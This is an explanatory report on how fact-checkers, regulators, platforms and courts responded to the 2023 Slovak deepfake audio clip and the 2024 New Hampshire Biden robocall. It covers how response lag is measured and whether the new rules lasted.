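# How quickly regulators and platforms responded to viral election deepfakes, and whether the responses lasted

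## How response speed and lasting effect are measured

An election deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered audio clip, image or video in which a real politician or official seems to say or do something they did not. Since 2023, convincing examples have spread shortly before votes in Slovakia, the United States, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Hungary and elsewhere. Fact-checkers, election commissions, social media companies, regulators, courts and legislatures have all responded, some within hours and some long after the votes were counted. The questions for each deepfake are who acted, how long they took, and whether their actions still had any force when the same voters next went to the polls.

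People doctored political recordings before deepfakes existed. A cheapfake is a misleading recording made by ordinary editing, such as cutting or slowing, without AI. Paris and Donovan (2019) coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* and argued that successful deception had never required advanced processing. They defined a deepfake as a video in which machine learning had altered or generated "human bodies and faces". That definition excludes voice cloning, and the fakes that alarmed officials in Slovakia and New Hampshire were audio only. The distinction between deepfakes and cheapfakes matters mostly in law. A statute about AI-generated media does not cover a slowed-down video, while a company's policy on manipulated media may cover both kinds of fake.

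### The last days before a vote

To correct a fake, somebody has to notice the clip, somebody credible has to establish that it is false, and the correction has to reach the people who heard the original. A candidate can issue a denial in minutes but would also deny a genuine recording, so the denial proves little by itself. Doubt about whether a video is real can also do damage. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, point to Gabon, where the mere accusation that a video was a deepfake helped bring on a coup.

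Software does not yet make checking much faster for ordinary users. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of the chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material.

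The best public timing data on corrections come from X, where volunteers write Community Notes that are attached to misleading posts once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.8 million notes in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*. The first helpful note appeared a median of 15.3 hours after the post, but the mean was 65.7 hours because some notes arrive very late. Only 11.5% of notes reached the agreement required for publication. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system, also reports a typical delay of about 15 hours, by which time a post has usually reached 80% of its audience. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) gives the same 80% figure for engagement. Removals have taken a similar amount of time. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023),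 a study of Facebook around the 2021 Capitol riot, found that half of the posts removed in the baseline period were last seen within 21 hours of publication. That is fairly quick, but the posts in the data set had drawn 10.9 million engagements before they disappeared.

A correction that arrives a day late three weeks before an election can still circulate, and journalists can repeat it. With the same delay two days before the vote, most of the clip's audience has already seen it, and there may be no news cycle left to carry the correction. Some countries also ban campaigning or election coverage in the last hours before a vote. This silence period can keep broadcasters and rival candidates from rebutting a fake when a rebuttal would matter most. The standard example is Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, when a fake audio clip circulated two days before polling.

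### The stages of a response

Responses to a clip fall into seven stages, each with its own date:

1. **Denial or fact-check.** The person impersonated disowns the clip, or a newsroom or fact-checking group publishes findings on it.
2. **Official warning.** An election body, regulator or police force alerts the public, or issues an advisory, which is official guidance that carries no penalty of its own.
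3. **Platform action.** The service that carried or generated the clip labels it, reduces its distribution, removes it or suspends an account.
4. **Sanction.** An authority fines, charges or bans a person or company over the clip.
5. **New binding rule.** A legislature, regulator or court adopts a law, regulation, ruling or formal order that authorities can enforce against someone.
6. **Rule in force.** The duties in the rule begin to apply.
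7. **Rule tested.** Somebody uses the rule at a later election, or challenges it in court.

Real cases skip stages or go through them out of order. A prosecutor may charge the maker of a clip under an existing law, which can lead to a sanction without a new rule. Legislators may pass a law while a platform is still deciding what to do about the original post. Adoption and entry into force need separate dates because an election can fall between them. The gap can be very short. For example, India's amended rules on synthetic media appeared on 10 February 2026 and took effect ten days later.

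### Where the clock starts

Response lag is the time from the first known public posting of a clip to a given response. It is also commonly measured from the first post that went viral or from the first complaint to the platform, and the choice of starting point can change the measured lag by a factor of two or more.

In a hypothetical case, an anonymous account posts fake audio of a candidate to a small public channel at 20:00 on Thursday, three days before a Sunday election. At 09:00 on Friday, an influencer with a large following reposts the clip and it goes viral. The candidate's staff hear of it during the day. A newspaper publishes a fact-check at 16:00, and the staff file a complaint with the platform at 18:00. The election commission issues a warning at 09:00 on Saturday, and the platform removes the clip at noon, 19 hours before polls open.

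| Response | From first posting | From first viral post | From first complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check | 20 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours before the complaint |
| Official warning | 37 hours | 24 hours | 15 hours |
| Platform removal | 40 hours | 27 hours | 18 hours |

The platform's claim that it acted within 18 hours and a critic's claim that the clip was up for 40 hours can both be true.

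Companies and legislators usually measure response time from the complaint. The US Take It Down Act, for example, gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images shared without consent, so it would not cover most political fakes. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing it on 19 May 2026. For the invented clip, a 48-hour deadline would expire on Sunday at 18:00, eleven hours after voting began. India's 2026 amendment appears much stricter. Hairsine (2026) reported in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* that it cut the time for complying with official takedown requests from 36 hours to three. But the three hours run from when a platform receives a government or court order (ThePrint, *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs*, 2026). If the platform had received such an order at 11:00 on Saturday, the noon removal would have met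 the deadline with two hours to spare, though the clip would still have been public for 40 hours.

Response times look much longer when counted from posting than from notice, which is when the legal clock starts. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the European Union's public database of moderation decisions, which platforms must fill in under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. For content that platforms removed as illegal in 2024, it estimates the average time from posting to removal at about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. Most platforms reported a median of under 24 hours from notice to action. Truong and colleagues reconcile the two sets of figures by inferring that illegal material mostly sits unnoticed before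 anyone flags it. These figures are a poor guide to election clips, since copyright cases made up over 90% of the YouTube records and a viral fake of a party leader attracts complaints much sooner.

The first posting is the right starting point for measuring exposure, because voters can hear a clip whether or not anyone has complained about it. But the earliest copy may be gone by the time anybody looks, so a lag measured from the first known posting is a minimum. Measuring from the viral post is in some ways a fairer test of a platform, which can hardly be expected to catch every upload that only a few dozen people hear, but there is no agreed number of views that makes a clip viral. For laws, the choice of starting point hardly matters, because a difference of thirteen hours is negligible when a legislature may take nine months.

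### What counts as a lasting rule

A rule counts as lasting if it is binding, is still in force at the next major election in the same jurisdiction, and has been applied there at least once. Advisories do not qualify, even if officials reissue them. Platforms' own policies do not qualify either, because the companies can drop them at any time.

The date a binding rule was adopted is a weak measure of its success, because the rule can later be struck down, replaced or left unused. Two laws that were not about deepfakes show the first two outcomes. France's Loi Avia of 2020 required platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours, but the Constitutional Council struck it down on free-expression grounds, partly because the deadline left platforms no time to wait for a judge. Germany's Network Enforcement Act had a similar 24-hour limit and did operate, until the DSA replaced fixed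 deadlines of that kind with a duty to act "expeditiously".

The most debatable part of the definition is the requirement that someone apply the rule. "Applied" here means that an authority used the rule against an actual person, company or clip, for example in a removal order, a fine or a prosecution. A ban that deterred everyone from making election deepfakes would fail this test despite working perfectly. But without enforcement, there is no way to distinguish such a ban from one that nobody noticed. Where the next major election has not yet happened, it is not yet known whether the response lasted.

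Speed is separate from all of this, and from whether a response did any good. In the invented case, the commission's warning came after 37 hours, which is quick for a public body, but it was not binding. Had the platform ignored it, the clip would have stayed up through election day. A law passed eight months later would be too late for that vote but might matter a great deal at the next one.

Truong and colleagues give the clearest estimate of how the speed of removal changes its effect. They simulated about 10,000 accounts linked by real Twitter follower data and gave every illegal post the same chance of removal at each time step, so the share of posts still online after time *t* is e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is the average delay. With an average delay of one day, about 37% of posts are still up after a day and 14% after two. Compared with no removal, average delays under nine hours cut the spread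 of illegal posts by 95 to 100%. An average delay of one day cut the number of users reached and the number of views by only about 60%, and past 46 days removal made no real difference. The model treats illegal posts as no more shareable than others. A scandalous recording of a candidate is probably more shareable, in which case delay weakens the effect of removal more than these figures suggest.

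Announced measures, like fast ones, need to be checked for their effect. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion moderation actions that eight platforms reported over eight months around the European Parliament election of June 2024. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had described extensive election precautions in their risk assessments. Moderation volume rose slightly at most around the vote, and the researchers found no change in delays that they could tie to the election. Either the platforms changed little in practice or the database of reported actions is too coarse to show what they changed.

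Nobody has a good way to measure how a single clip affected votes. Walker and colleagues name the lack of causal evidence linking political deepfakes to real-world outcomes as one of the field's main gaps.

### Limits of the record

Famous incidents are over-represented in the evidence. Walker and colleagues built the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, one of the more careful collections, by starting from English-language posts and news reports about prominent fakes and following links from there. They began with the United States and at first left out audio-only clips, so the two audio cases that officials discuss most fell outside the initial scope. The volume of less prominent material is large. Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026) reported a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks US political advertising, of 220 AI-generated political ads backed by $137 million through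 11 October 2026. Few of those ads will have a case history. This bias probably makes regulators and platforms look more responsive than they are, because fakes that drew no response also drew little coverage, and the known response times come mostly from clips that somebody thought worth pursuing.

Platforms rarely publish the time at which they removed a given clip, and the EU database mostly does not fill this gap. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million records from the second half of 2025 and note that the entries cannot be linked to specific pieces of content. X's entries also look unreliable as a record of deepfake removals. The company filed almost all of its roughly 218,000 records as synthetic media, but nearly every record shows a human decision on the day the content was created,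 which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Tessa and colleagues had earlier found that X's delay was exactly zero throughout the 2024 data.

The largest platforms also publish summary reports twice a year, and since early 2026 these have followed a common template. The template makes it possible to compare moderation volumes across services, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) points out. But six-month totals do not show how quickly a platform removed a particular clip. Those times come from company statements to reporters, from fact-checkers who noticed that a link had stopped working, and occasionally from court papers, and these sources do not always agree.

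Outsiders cannot search WhatsApp chats or closed Telegram groups, count how many people played a voice note, or see when it first arrived. Phone calls leave even less evidence unless a recipient records them. When a clip moves from a family group chat to Facebook, the response time can be measured only from its appearance on Facebook, so the real response time is longer by an amount nobody can determine.

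## Slovakia, 2023: a fake audio clip two days before the vote

Slovakia held an early parliamentary election on Saturday, 30 September 2023. The front-runners were Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, who had promised to stop sending weapons to Ukraine, and Progressive Slovakia, a liberal pro-European party led by Michal Šimečka. On the Thursday before the vote, a video lasting 2 minutes 13 seconds began to spread. It showed still photographs of Šimečka and Monika Tódová, an investigative reporter at the newspaper Denník N. On the soundtrack they seemed to discuss buying votes in Roma settlements and how to hide a bribe to Tódová. Somebody had invented the conversation, faked both voices with AI, and added subtitles because the sound was poor.

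Voters had already heard other AI-generated voices in this campaign. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes a clip of 26 September in which a fake Šimečka voice said he planned to raise beer prices by 70 to 100%. It also describes videos that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reportedly left up because they carried a disclaimer and were considered satire. The vote-buying clip became the best known, probably because it appeared when rivals and officials were least free to respond.

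### The first eleven hours

The International Press Institute (IPI) reconstructed the day with the German newspaper taz. Telegram had preserved the video file's creation time, 10:04. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and Supreme Court president who supports Russia's invasion of Ukraine, posted the video to his Telegram channel. He had forwarded it from a hidden account called "Gabika Ha", which is as far back as the clip has been traced. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) found that Harabin's channel had forwarded material from the same account 27 times before. The hidden account may have shared the clip privately before Harabin posted it, but for at most about two hours, because the file was created at 10:04.

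The clip reached a mass audience at around 15:05, when Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook. About fifteen minutes later, a Facebook user sent Tódová the link. She thought it so stupid that she laughed, but her newspaper reported it to the police and at 15:58 posted a short statement calling the video a hoax. The police published a general warning at 16:41. The news agency AFP, which fact-checks Facebook posts in Slovakia for Meta, published its analysis at 21:51.

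| Event | Time | After Harabin's Telegram post | After Marček's Facebook post |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP starts checking | 15:45 | 3 h 40 min | 40 min |
| Denník N calls the clip a hoax | 15:58 | 3 h 53 min | 53 min |
| Police warning | 16:41 | 4 h 36 min | 1 h 36 min |
| AFP publishes its fact-check | 21:51 | 9 h 46 min | 6 h 46 min |
| Denník N publishes a longer rebuttal | 22:47 | 10 h 42 min | 7 h 42 min |

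The clip appeared on Telegram three hours before it appeared on Facebook, so Denník N's denial took over four times as long measured from the Telegram post as from the Facebook post. WIRED's *Slovakia’s Election Deepfakes Show AI Is a Danger to Democracy* (2023) starts its account with the Facebook post and leaves out those three hours.

AFP took six hours from its first look to publication, probably because nobody had a dependable way to test the audio. Robert Barca, the fact-checker, told Kőváry Sólymos that he knew of no affordable and reliable method for detecting AI-generated recordings. He asked specialists in technology, social platforms and hybrid threats for their opinions, then listed the passages where the intonation and melody of the speech sounded artificial. AFP's verdict, as quoted in ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023), was that no instrument could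 identify AI content with absolute certainty, but that the recording had several anomalies and the voices were not natural. Šimečka was blunter in his denial on X ("colossal, evident piece of nonsense").

Even so, AFP was quicker than Community Notes on X, where a helpful note takes a median of 15 hours to appear. AFP was also lucky in a way, because Meta had not alerted Barca to Marček's posts and he heard about them from contacts in the expert community.

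### What the silence period prevented

Slovakia bans campaigning from 48 hours before election day, as ODIHR (2023), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, noted in June. The ban therefore began at midnight on Wednesday night, and Harabin posted the clip about twelve hours later.

The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), a translation of an article from the Czech weekly Respekt, reports that the ban kept the media and the government from publishing specific statements about the clip. Officials could say only that it concerned the chairman of one of the parties. The police warned people to beware of fake videos and recordings made with AI but named nobody, so a voter who had just heard the clip would have had to guess that the police meant that one.

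In practice the ban did not silence everyone. Denník N and AFP both called the clip a hoax while the ban was in force. The people spreading the clip ignored the ban, and Marček did not answer when reporters asked whether he saw a problem with sharing a fake during the silence. Foreign broadcasters also ignored the ban. Hungarian state media, which many in Slovakia's Hungarian minority follow, carried an interview with Fico. On Friday evening the Russian state channel Rossiya 1 broadcast Harabin saying there were many signs that the election was rigged.

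The rebuttal probably lost about a day of coverage to the silence period. AFP's analysis came out late on Thursday evening, and in an ordinary week Friday's newspapers, television news and campaign events could have carried it. Nearly a third of voters had still been undecided a week earlier, according to The Dial. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) call the silence period a remnant from the era of legacy media. That seems right, because the rule restrains newspapers, broadcasters and officials, who follow it, but does little about an anonymous account on Telegram.

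### How many people the clip reached

Harabin's Telegram post had more than 13,000 views and almost 500 shares when Kőváry Sólymos checked it. Marček's Facebook posts drew about 50,000 views and 3,236 re-shares. Barca put the total at more than 100,000 views, plus another 30,000 from a single Instagram post. The interior ministry's Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats, which tracked foreign influence campaigns, estimated more than 5,000 re-shares in all.

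The Dial gives the same Facebook and Instagram figures as numbers of people, which overstates the reach if some users played the clip more than once. But the figures leave out a lot, including the chain emails in which people forwarded the audio with a transcript. Daniel Milo, who ran the hybrid-threats centre, said his staff caught "just the tip of the iceberg" because they could not see into closed groups. A search with CrowdTangle, Meta's research tool at the time, found only 20 Facebook posts about the clip on public pages, groups and verified profiles, because the tool did not cover the ordinary personal accounts that had done most of the spreading.

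Nobody has published hourly view counts, so it is impossible to say how much of the audience heard the clip before the first denial at 15:58 or before AFP's label at around 22:00. Bloomberg's *Trolls in Slovakian Election Tap AI Deepfakes to Spread Disinfo* (2023) reported on Friday that users were still sharing it on Facebook, Instagram and Telegram.

### What the platforms did

Slovakia's media regulator, the Council for Media Services, concluded independently that the recording was a forgery. The Dial reports that it contacted Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and TikTok about three hours later and asked them to block the clip or label it as fake. TikTok responded first, "in the early afternoon", and Meta had begun blocking posts by late evening.

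The time of TikTok's response is doubtful. Three hours after Harabin's post was already 15:05, and IPI reports that the clip reached TikTok only at about 16:00, so late afternoon is more likely. The time of Meta's response is clearer. Meta responded at about the time AFP marked specific posts as false in Meta's internal system and linked to its article, roughly seven hours after Marček's post and ten after Harabin's.

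Accounts differ on what Meta then did. Kőváry Sólymos writes that Facebook, YouTube and TikTok "blocked or deleted" the content after the regulator's alert, but the same article, published on 8 November, reports that Marček's post was still on his profile 41 days after he posted it, with a fact-check label. IPI found the clip still available on Facebook and Telegram in 2024. Women Press Freedom's *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová* (2023) states that a removal request to Meta went unanswered, and that Meta's policy on manipulated media covered only video at the time. Meta most likely took down some copies and labelled others, including the one with the largest audience. Those who described posts as blocked may instead have meant the warning that Facebook places over posts its fact-checkers have rated false.

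Telegram is the simplest case. It did nothing, and Harabin's post stayed where it was.

In a report of 17 October 2023, the hybrid-threats centre called the platforms' response to official notices slow, ineffective and above all inadequate, as summarised in Agence Europe's *DSA, Slovakian centre for combating hybrid threats regrets ineffectiveness of measures* (2023). Officials had reported one video to Meta 48 times, and Meta had dealt with barely more than half of those reports. This may or may not have been the vote-buying clip. By 25 October the European Commission had sent Meta and other companies formal requests for information under the Digital Services Act. Milo thought the Slovak state had "reacted well", and the timings mostly support this. The police responded in four and a half hours and the regulator contacted five platforms the same day, but neither could compel Telegram to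 act in time.

### The claim that the clip swung the election

Smer won with 22.9% of the vote, ahead of Progressive Slovakia with just under 18%, and Fico formed a three-party coalition two weeks later. The Dial wrote in an article's strapline that a digitally altered video "swung a recent national election", but acknowledged in the article itself that there is no way to gauge the effect definitively. Other newspapers asked whether this was the first election decided by a deepfake.

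Much of the suspicion came from the exit polls, in which Šimečka appeared to be ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik reply that Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and were less willing to talk to them, so the polls understated his vote. Besides, pollsters interview people who have just voted, so an exit poll would have recorded any votes the clip had changed. A gap between the exit poll and the count is therefore evidence of bad polling, not of the clip's influence.

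Forecasts made before the vote also support this. The night before the election, a report on Rossiya 1, which is not a neutral broadcaster, cited sociologists who expected Smer to win 18 to 25% of the vote and Progressive Slovakia 15 to 20%. Both parties' results fell within those ranges.

The clip is unlikely to have decided the election, though it could have. Roughly three million people voted, so the gap of five percentage points was about 150,000 votes. To account for that gap, the clip would have had to make some 75,000 people switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. That is more than half of all the recorded views on Facebook and Instagram, and many of those views came from followers of Marček, who were unlikely to vote for Šimečka anyway. If the clip only kept Progressive Slovakia voters at home, it would have had to deter about 150,000 of them.

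De Nadal and Jančárik put more weight on long-standing conditions. Pro-Kremlin websites and accounts had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010, many Slovaks felt a cultural tie to Russia, and support for Ukraine was fading under the strain of energy prices and refugee arrivals. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and over half believed false stories about election manipulation. Under these conditions, voters would have been receptive to Fico even without the deepfake.

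But they do not go as far as calling the clip harmless. Encrypted messaging hides much of what people share, and studies that find little misinformation online tend to come from countries with more trust in the news. They also stress the role of politicians. Fico kept silent about the clip, while Harabin and Marček presented it to their followers as real.

Low trust might also have made the clip less persuasive, since many listeners already believed its message. An effect on turnout is more plausible. Ján Hargaš, who handled disinformation attacks for Progressive Slovakia, thought the beer-price clip led people to vote in order to stop the party, and a tape about stolen votes could have done the same. That is a party insider's guess, and no survey included questions about either clip that could test it.

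### The criminal case

Tódová filed a criminal complaint for defamation and damage to the rights of others, as IPI's *Deepfake audio of Denník N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse* reports. On 9 January 2024, 103 days after the clip appeared, the prosecutor's office refused to open an investigation. Tódová told taz that the prosecutors saw no criminal offence.

Two months later the case seemed to have resumed. Women Press Freedom reports that Tódová testified on 6 March 2024 and that the prosecutor was investigating. IPI's timeline ends with the January refusal, although the study it appears in covers Slovak politics into August 2024. The two accounts could both be right if somebody successfully challenged the refusal or if the testimony belonged to separate proceedings, but neither explains the discrepancy. No later step in the case is publicly known, nor is any charge against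 the person who made the clip or the politicians who spread it.

The maker would have been hard to find in any case, because the clip could be traced only as far as a hidden Telegram account, but the distributors were easy to identify. Harabin first told reporters that he did not remember sharing the clip, and in March 2024 his spokesman called sharing it a "private decision". Harabin stood for president that month and won 11.7% of the vote.

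### Whether Slovakia changed its rules

Slovakia does not appear to have adopted any rule on deepfakes because of the clip. The regulator that contacted the platforms was acting under a 2022 media law. The EU's Digital Services Act also dates from 2022, although it has applied in full only since February 2024.

The closest thing to a legal response came 26 months after the election. On 11 December 2025 parliament amended the Criminal Code by 76 votes to 60, in a fast-tracked bill mainly about petty theft. According to *House Approves 'Three Strikes' Rule, Changes Status of Cooperating Defendants*, a report by the Slovak state news agency TASR, members of parliament added a provision during the second reading that widens the offence of obstructing an election campaign. The offence now includes breaking the ban on publishing information about parties or candidates from 48 hours before election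 day until voting ends, if the conduct is linked to a foreign power or foreign actor. A related provision sets a prison sentence of up to a year for illegally campaigning for or against a party in cooperation with a foreign power.

The amendment is unlikely to be connected to the clip. Its explanatory report mentions foreign influence on the 2023 election, but TASR does not mention the clip, and the governing coalition was the one that had won in 2023. When a reporter asked Fico that autumn how he planned to address deepfakes, he declined to comment. President Peter Pellegrini, who signed the amendment on 23 December, explained his support for the election provision by pointing to other countries and "organisations financed by foreign capital", as TASR's *President Signs Amendment to Penal Code* reports. This sounds more like a concern about foreign-funded groups than about cloned voices.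 De Nadal and Jančárik had warned that alarm over misinformation can lead to laws that governments use to police political debate, and adding an election offence to a theft bill at second reading does little to ease that worry.

The new offence would also have been of little use in 2023. It requires a foreign link, whether or not a recording is fake or made with AI, and prosecutors had no such link for this clip. Russia's foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, had accused the United States the same morning of interfering on behalf of Progressive Slovakia. The state news agency RIA Novosti carried his statement at 10:43 Bratislava time, 39 minutes after the video file was created. Milo saw "similar features" in the statement and the clip but said his centre could not prove a connection.

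Slovakia is probably less able to respond to the next clip than it was in 2023. After the election Fico removed Milo, who had coordinated the official reaction. In March 2024 Ružičková judged in *Concerns about disinformation and deepfake content are growing in Slovakia* that the country was still poorly prepared. AI fakes kept appearing in the weeks before that spring's presidential election. KInIT's *Three quarters of Slovaks perceive the spread of disinformation as a threat* describes an AI-generated American passport for the pro-Western candidate Ivan Korčok and a deepfake of Fico advertising a fraudulent investment scheme.

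The next parliamentary election is due in 2027. If prosecutors use the amended offence then, Slovakia will have a lasting rule on foreign interference during the silence period, but the rule would still not cover a domestic politician who posts a cloned voice on the Thursday before the vote.

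## New Hampshire, 2024: the Biden robocall

Less than four months after the Slovak election, another fake voice reached voters two days before a vote, this time by telephone. On the evening of Sunday, 21 January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a call or voicemail in a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's. The state was holding its presidential primary on Tuesday, and a committee of Biden's supporters was asking Democrats to write his name on the ballot. The voice used one of his favourite words, "malarkey", and told listeners to "save your vote for the November election", although people could vote in both.

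### How the calls were made and sent

The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks and broadcasting, gives the fullest account. It fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls. Kramer said he had worked on campaigns in 38 states. At 8:57 on Saturday morning, he emailed a script to a street magician he knew who could use AI tools. The magician ran it through software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, and sent back two recordings at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

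Kramer also wanted the caller ID spoofed, or falsified. He chose a New Hampshire number because people there would be more likely to answer it. The number belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party and the treasurer of the write-in committee. He found it in the committee's federal filings. The recording ended with a sentence in a different voice telling people to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls.

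Voice Broadcasting, a robocall firm, took Kramer's order and dialled the numbers on equipment belonging to its sister company, Life Corporation. Life passed the calls to a carrier, Lingo Telecom, which put them on the public network. American carriers attach a digital signature to each call, and the top grade of signature means the carrier vouches for the caller's right to use the number shown. Lingo gave these calls the top grade without checking, which made other carriers less likely to notice the spoofing, according to the FCC (2024).

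The last call went out at 7:12 p.m. on Sunday, 34 hours after Kramer sent the script. The FCC's figure of 9,581 calls is the safest because it comes from the records of Life, the company whose equipment dialled them. Other counts range from the 5,000 recipients Kramer remembered to the 13,235 calls that plaintiffs in a later lawsuit attributed to Lingo alone.

### How investigators found Kramer

At about 6:17 p.m., two minutes after the calls were scheduled to start, a man phoned Sullivan to ask about a political call he had just received from her number. Ten more strangers had phoned by 8 p.m. She emailed a complaint to the state attorney general's office at 9:11 a.m. on Monday.

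Kramer told the magician that a spoofed call could not be traced, but spoofing changes only the number shown on the recipient's phone. Each carrier still knows which company handed it the call. Two call-blocking companies, YouMail and Nomorobo, helped identify the calls, and a telecoms consortium called the Industry Traceback Group traced them back from carrier to carrier. On 6 February the attorney general publicly identified the source as Life Corporation and its owner, Walter Monk, in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024).

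Kramer's name took longer to become public. The magician told NBC News about him on 23 February, day 33, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later. Investigators probably already knew, since the FCC cites Life's subpoena response of 7 February as evidence that Kramer was the client. In Slovakia, the deepfake had been traced only as far as a hidden Telegram account. Kramer was easier to find because he had placed an order with a company that kept his emails.

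### The timetable

| Response | Date | Days after the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general's public warning | 22 January 2024 | 1 |
| Reported suspension of the ElevenLabs account | 26 January | 5 |
| Cease-and-desist letters to Life and Lingo | 6 February | 16 |
| FCC ruling on AI voices takes effect | 8 February | 18 |
| Voters and the League of Women Voters sue | 14 March | 53 |
| FCC proposes fines; New Hampshire indicts Kramer | 23 May | 123 |
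| Lingo settles for $1 million | 21 August | 213 |
| FCC fines Kramer $6 million | 26 September | 249 |
| US general election | 5 November | 289 |
| Jury acquits Kramer | 13 June 2025 | 509 |
| Federal court enters judgment against Kramer | 21 November 2025 | 670 |

Only the first response in the table could have helped anyone voting in the primary. The calls were over in an hour, and there was no post for a platform to take down, so voters needed a correction. They got one on Monday from news organisations, the White House press secretary and the attorney general's office. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024) described the message, told voters to disregard it entirely, and explained that voting on Tuesday would not stop them voting in November. The Slovak police had responded faster, in four and a half hours, but their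 warning was vague because of the silence period there.

No one knows how many people the calls kept from voting. The three voters who sued had recognised that the calls were fake, and they all voted.

ElevenLabs reportedly banned the account blamed for the audio within five days, although the evidence for this is thin. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Bans Account Blamed for Biden Audio Deepfakes* (2024) is timestamped 26 January and relies on one unnamed source. The company told reporters that it could not comment on specific incidents. It had a way to find the user because it required a credit card for voice cloning.

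ElevenLabs' own detection tool at first failed to recognise the recording. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) report in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account* that when Bloomberg tested the recording, the tool gave a 2% chance that it was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. Pindrop, a voice-fraud detection company, then removed the background noise and silence, cut the recording into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech generators. It concluded that the voice almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. When Bloomberg ran the cleaned-up version through ElevenLabs' tool, it gave an 84% match. Phone lines strip out much of what such detectors rely on, so the tool did worse on the kind of recording voters had received.

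Lingo, the carrier, suspended service to Life once it learned of the investigation. The date is not public, but it was before the letters of 6 February. In those letters, the attorney general ordered Life to stop violating the state's voter-suppression law, and the FCC told Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. The FCC also warned Lingo that other carriers would be free to block all of its traffic if it did not fix the problem within 48 hours. The FCC could make this threat, a serious one for a phone company, without first winning a case.

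### What the FCC ruling changed

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most calls to homes that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", unless the person called has agreed beforehand. Congress did not define "artificial". The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) treats a cloned voice as artificial because no person is speaking the words, so the existing restrictions apply to it. Callers who use AI voices therefore need prior consent and must identify themselves at the start of the message.

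The FCC could do this in 18 days because it was interpreting an existing law. It had also opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls on 16 November 2023, 66 days before the Biden calls, and had written then that voice cloning appeared to fall under the 1991 ban. On 16 January, five days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general urged it to confirm that reading. No commenter on the inquiry opposed this interpretation, and a federal appeals court had described an artificial voice in similar terms in 2023.

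The ruling was probably coming anyway, and the calls sped it up, perhaps by weeks or months. FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel announced her proposal on 31 January, day 10, according to Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*. The ruling's text shows that the FCC adopted it on 2 February, six days before releasing it. Kramer took the credit, telling an interviewer that without him "these regulations would have never changed", but the dates make that unlikely.

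The FCC announced the ruling under the headline "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", which overstates it. The law firm Wiley pointed out the next day, in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), that AI-voiced calls are still legal under the same restrictions as other recorded calls. The FCC's guidance allows campaigns to send prerecorded calls to landlines without consent, so a campaign that cloned a rival's voice might stay within the 1991 law when calling landlines if it gave its own name and offered a working way to opt out.

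The ruling also was not needed to deal with the Biden calls, because they played a recording and the 1991 law already covered any "prerecorded" voice, human or not. In 2023 the FCC used the same law to fine John Burkman and Jacob Wohl more than $5 million over robocalls meant to suppress votes in 2020. The ruling matters most for AI systems that hold live conversations, where a caller might otherwise argue that there was no recording.

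### Why the fine rested on caller ID

The FCC punished Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 rather than its new ruling. The act makes it illegal to knowingly transmit misleading caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC therefore had to show what Kramer knew and intended, but not that anyone had believed him. Most of the evidence for this came from Kramer, who told investigators that using Sullivan's number "was a deliberate move by me".

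The FCC arrived at $6 million by checking a sample of 3,000 calls, charging $1,000 for each, and doubling the total because the conduct was intentional, harmful and egregious. The legal maximum was $14,067 per call. The commissioners also listed the misuse of AI among their reasons for a heavier penalty. But the offence was using a false number, which Kramer could also have done with a human impressionist. The law firm Cooley (2024) noted in June that neither Kramer's nor Lingo's proposed fine was for the AI voice.

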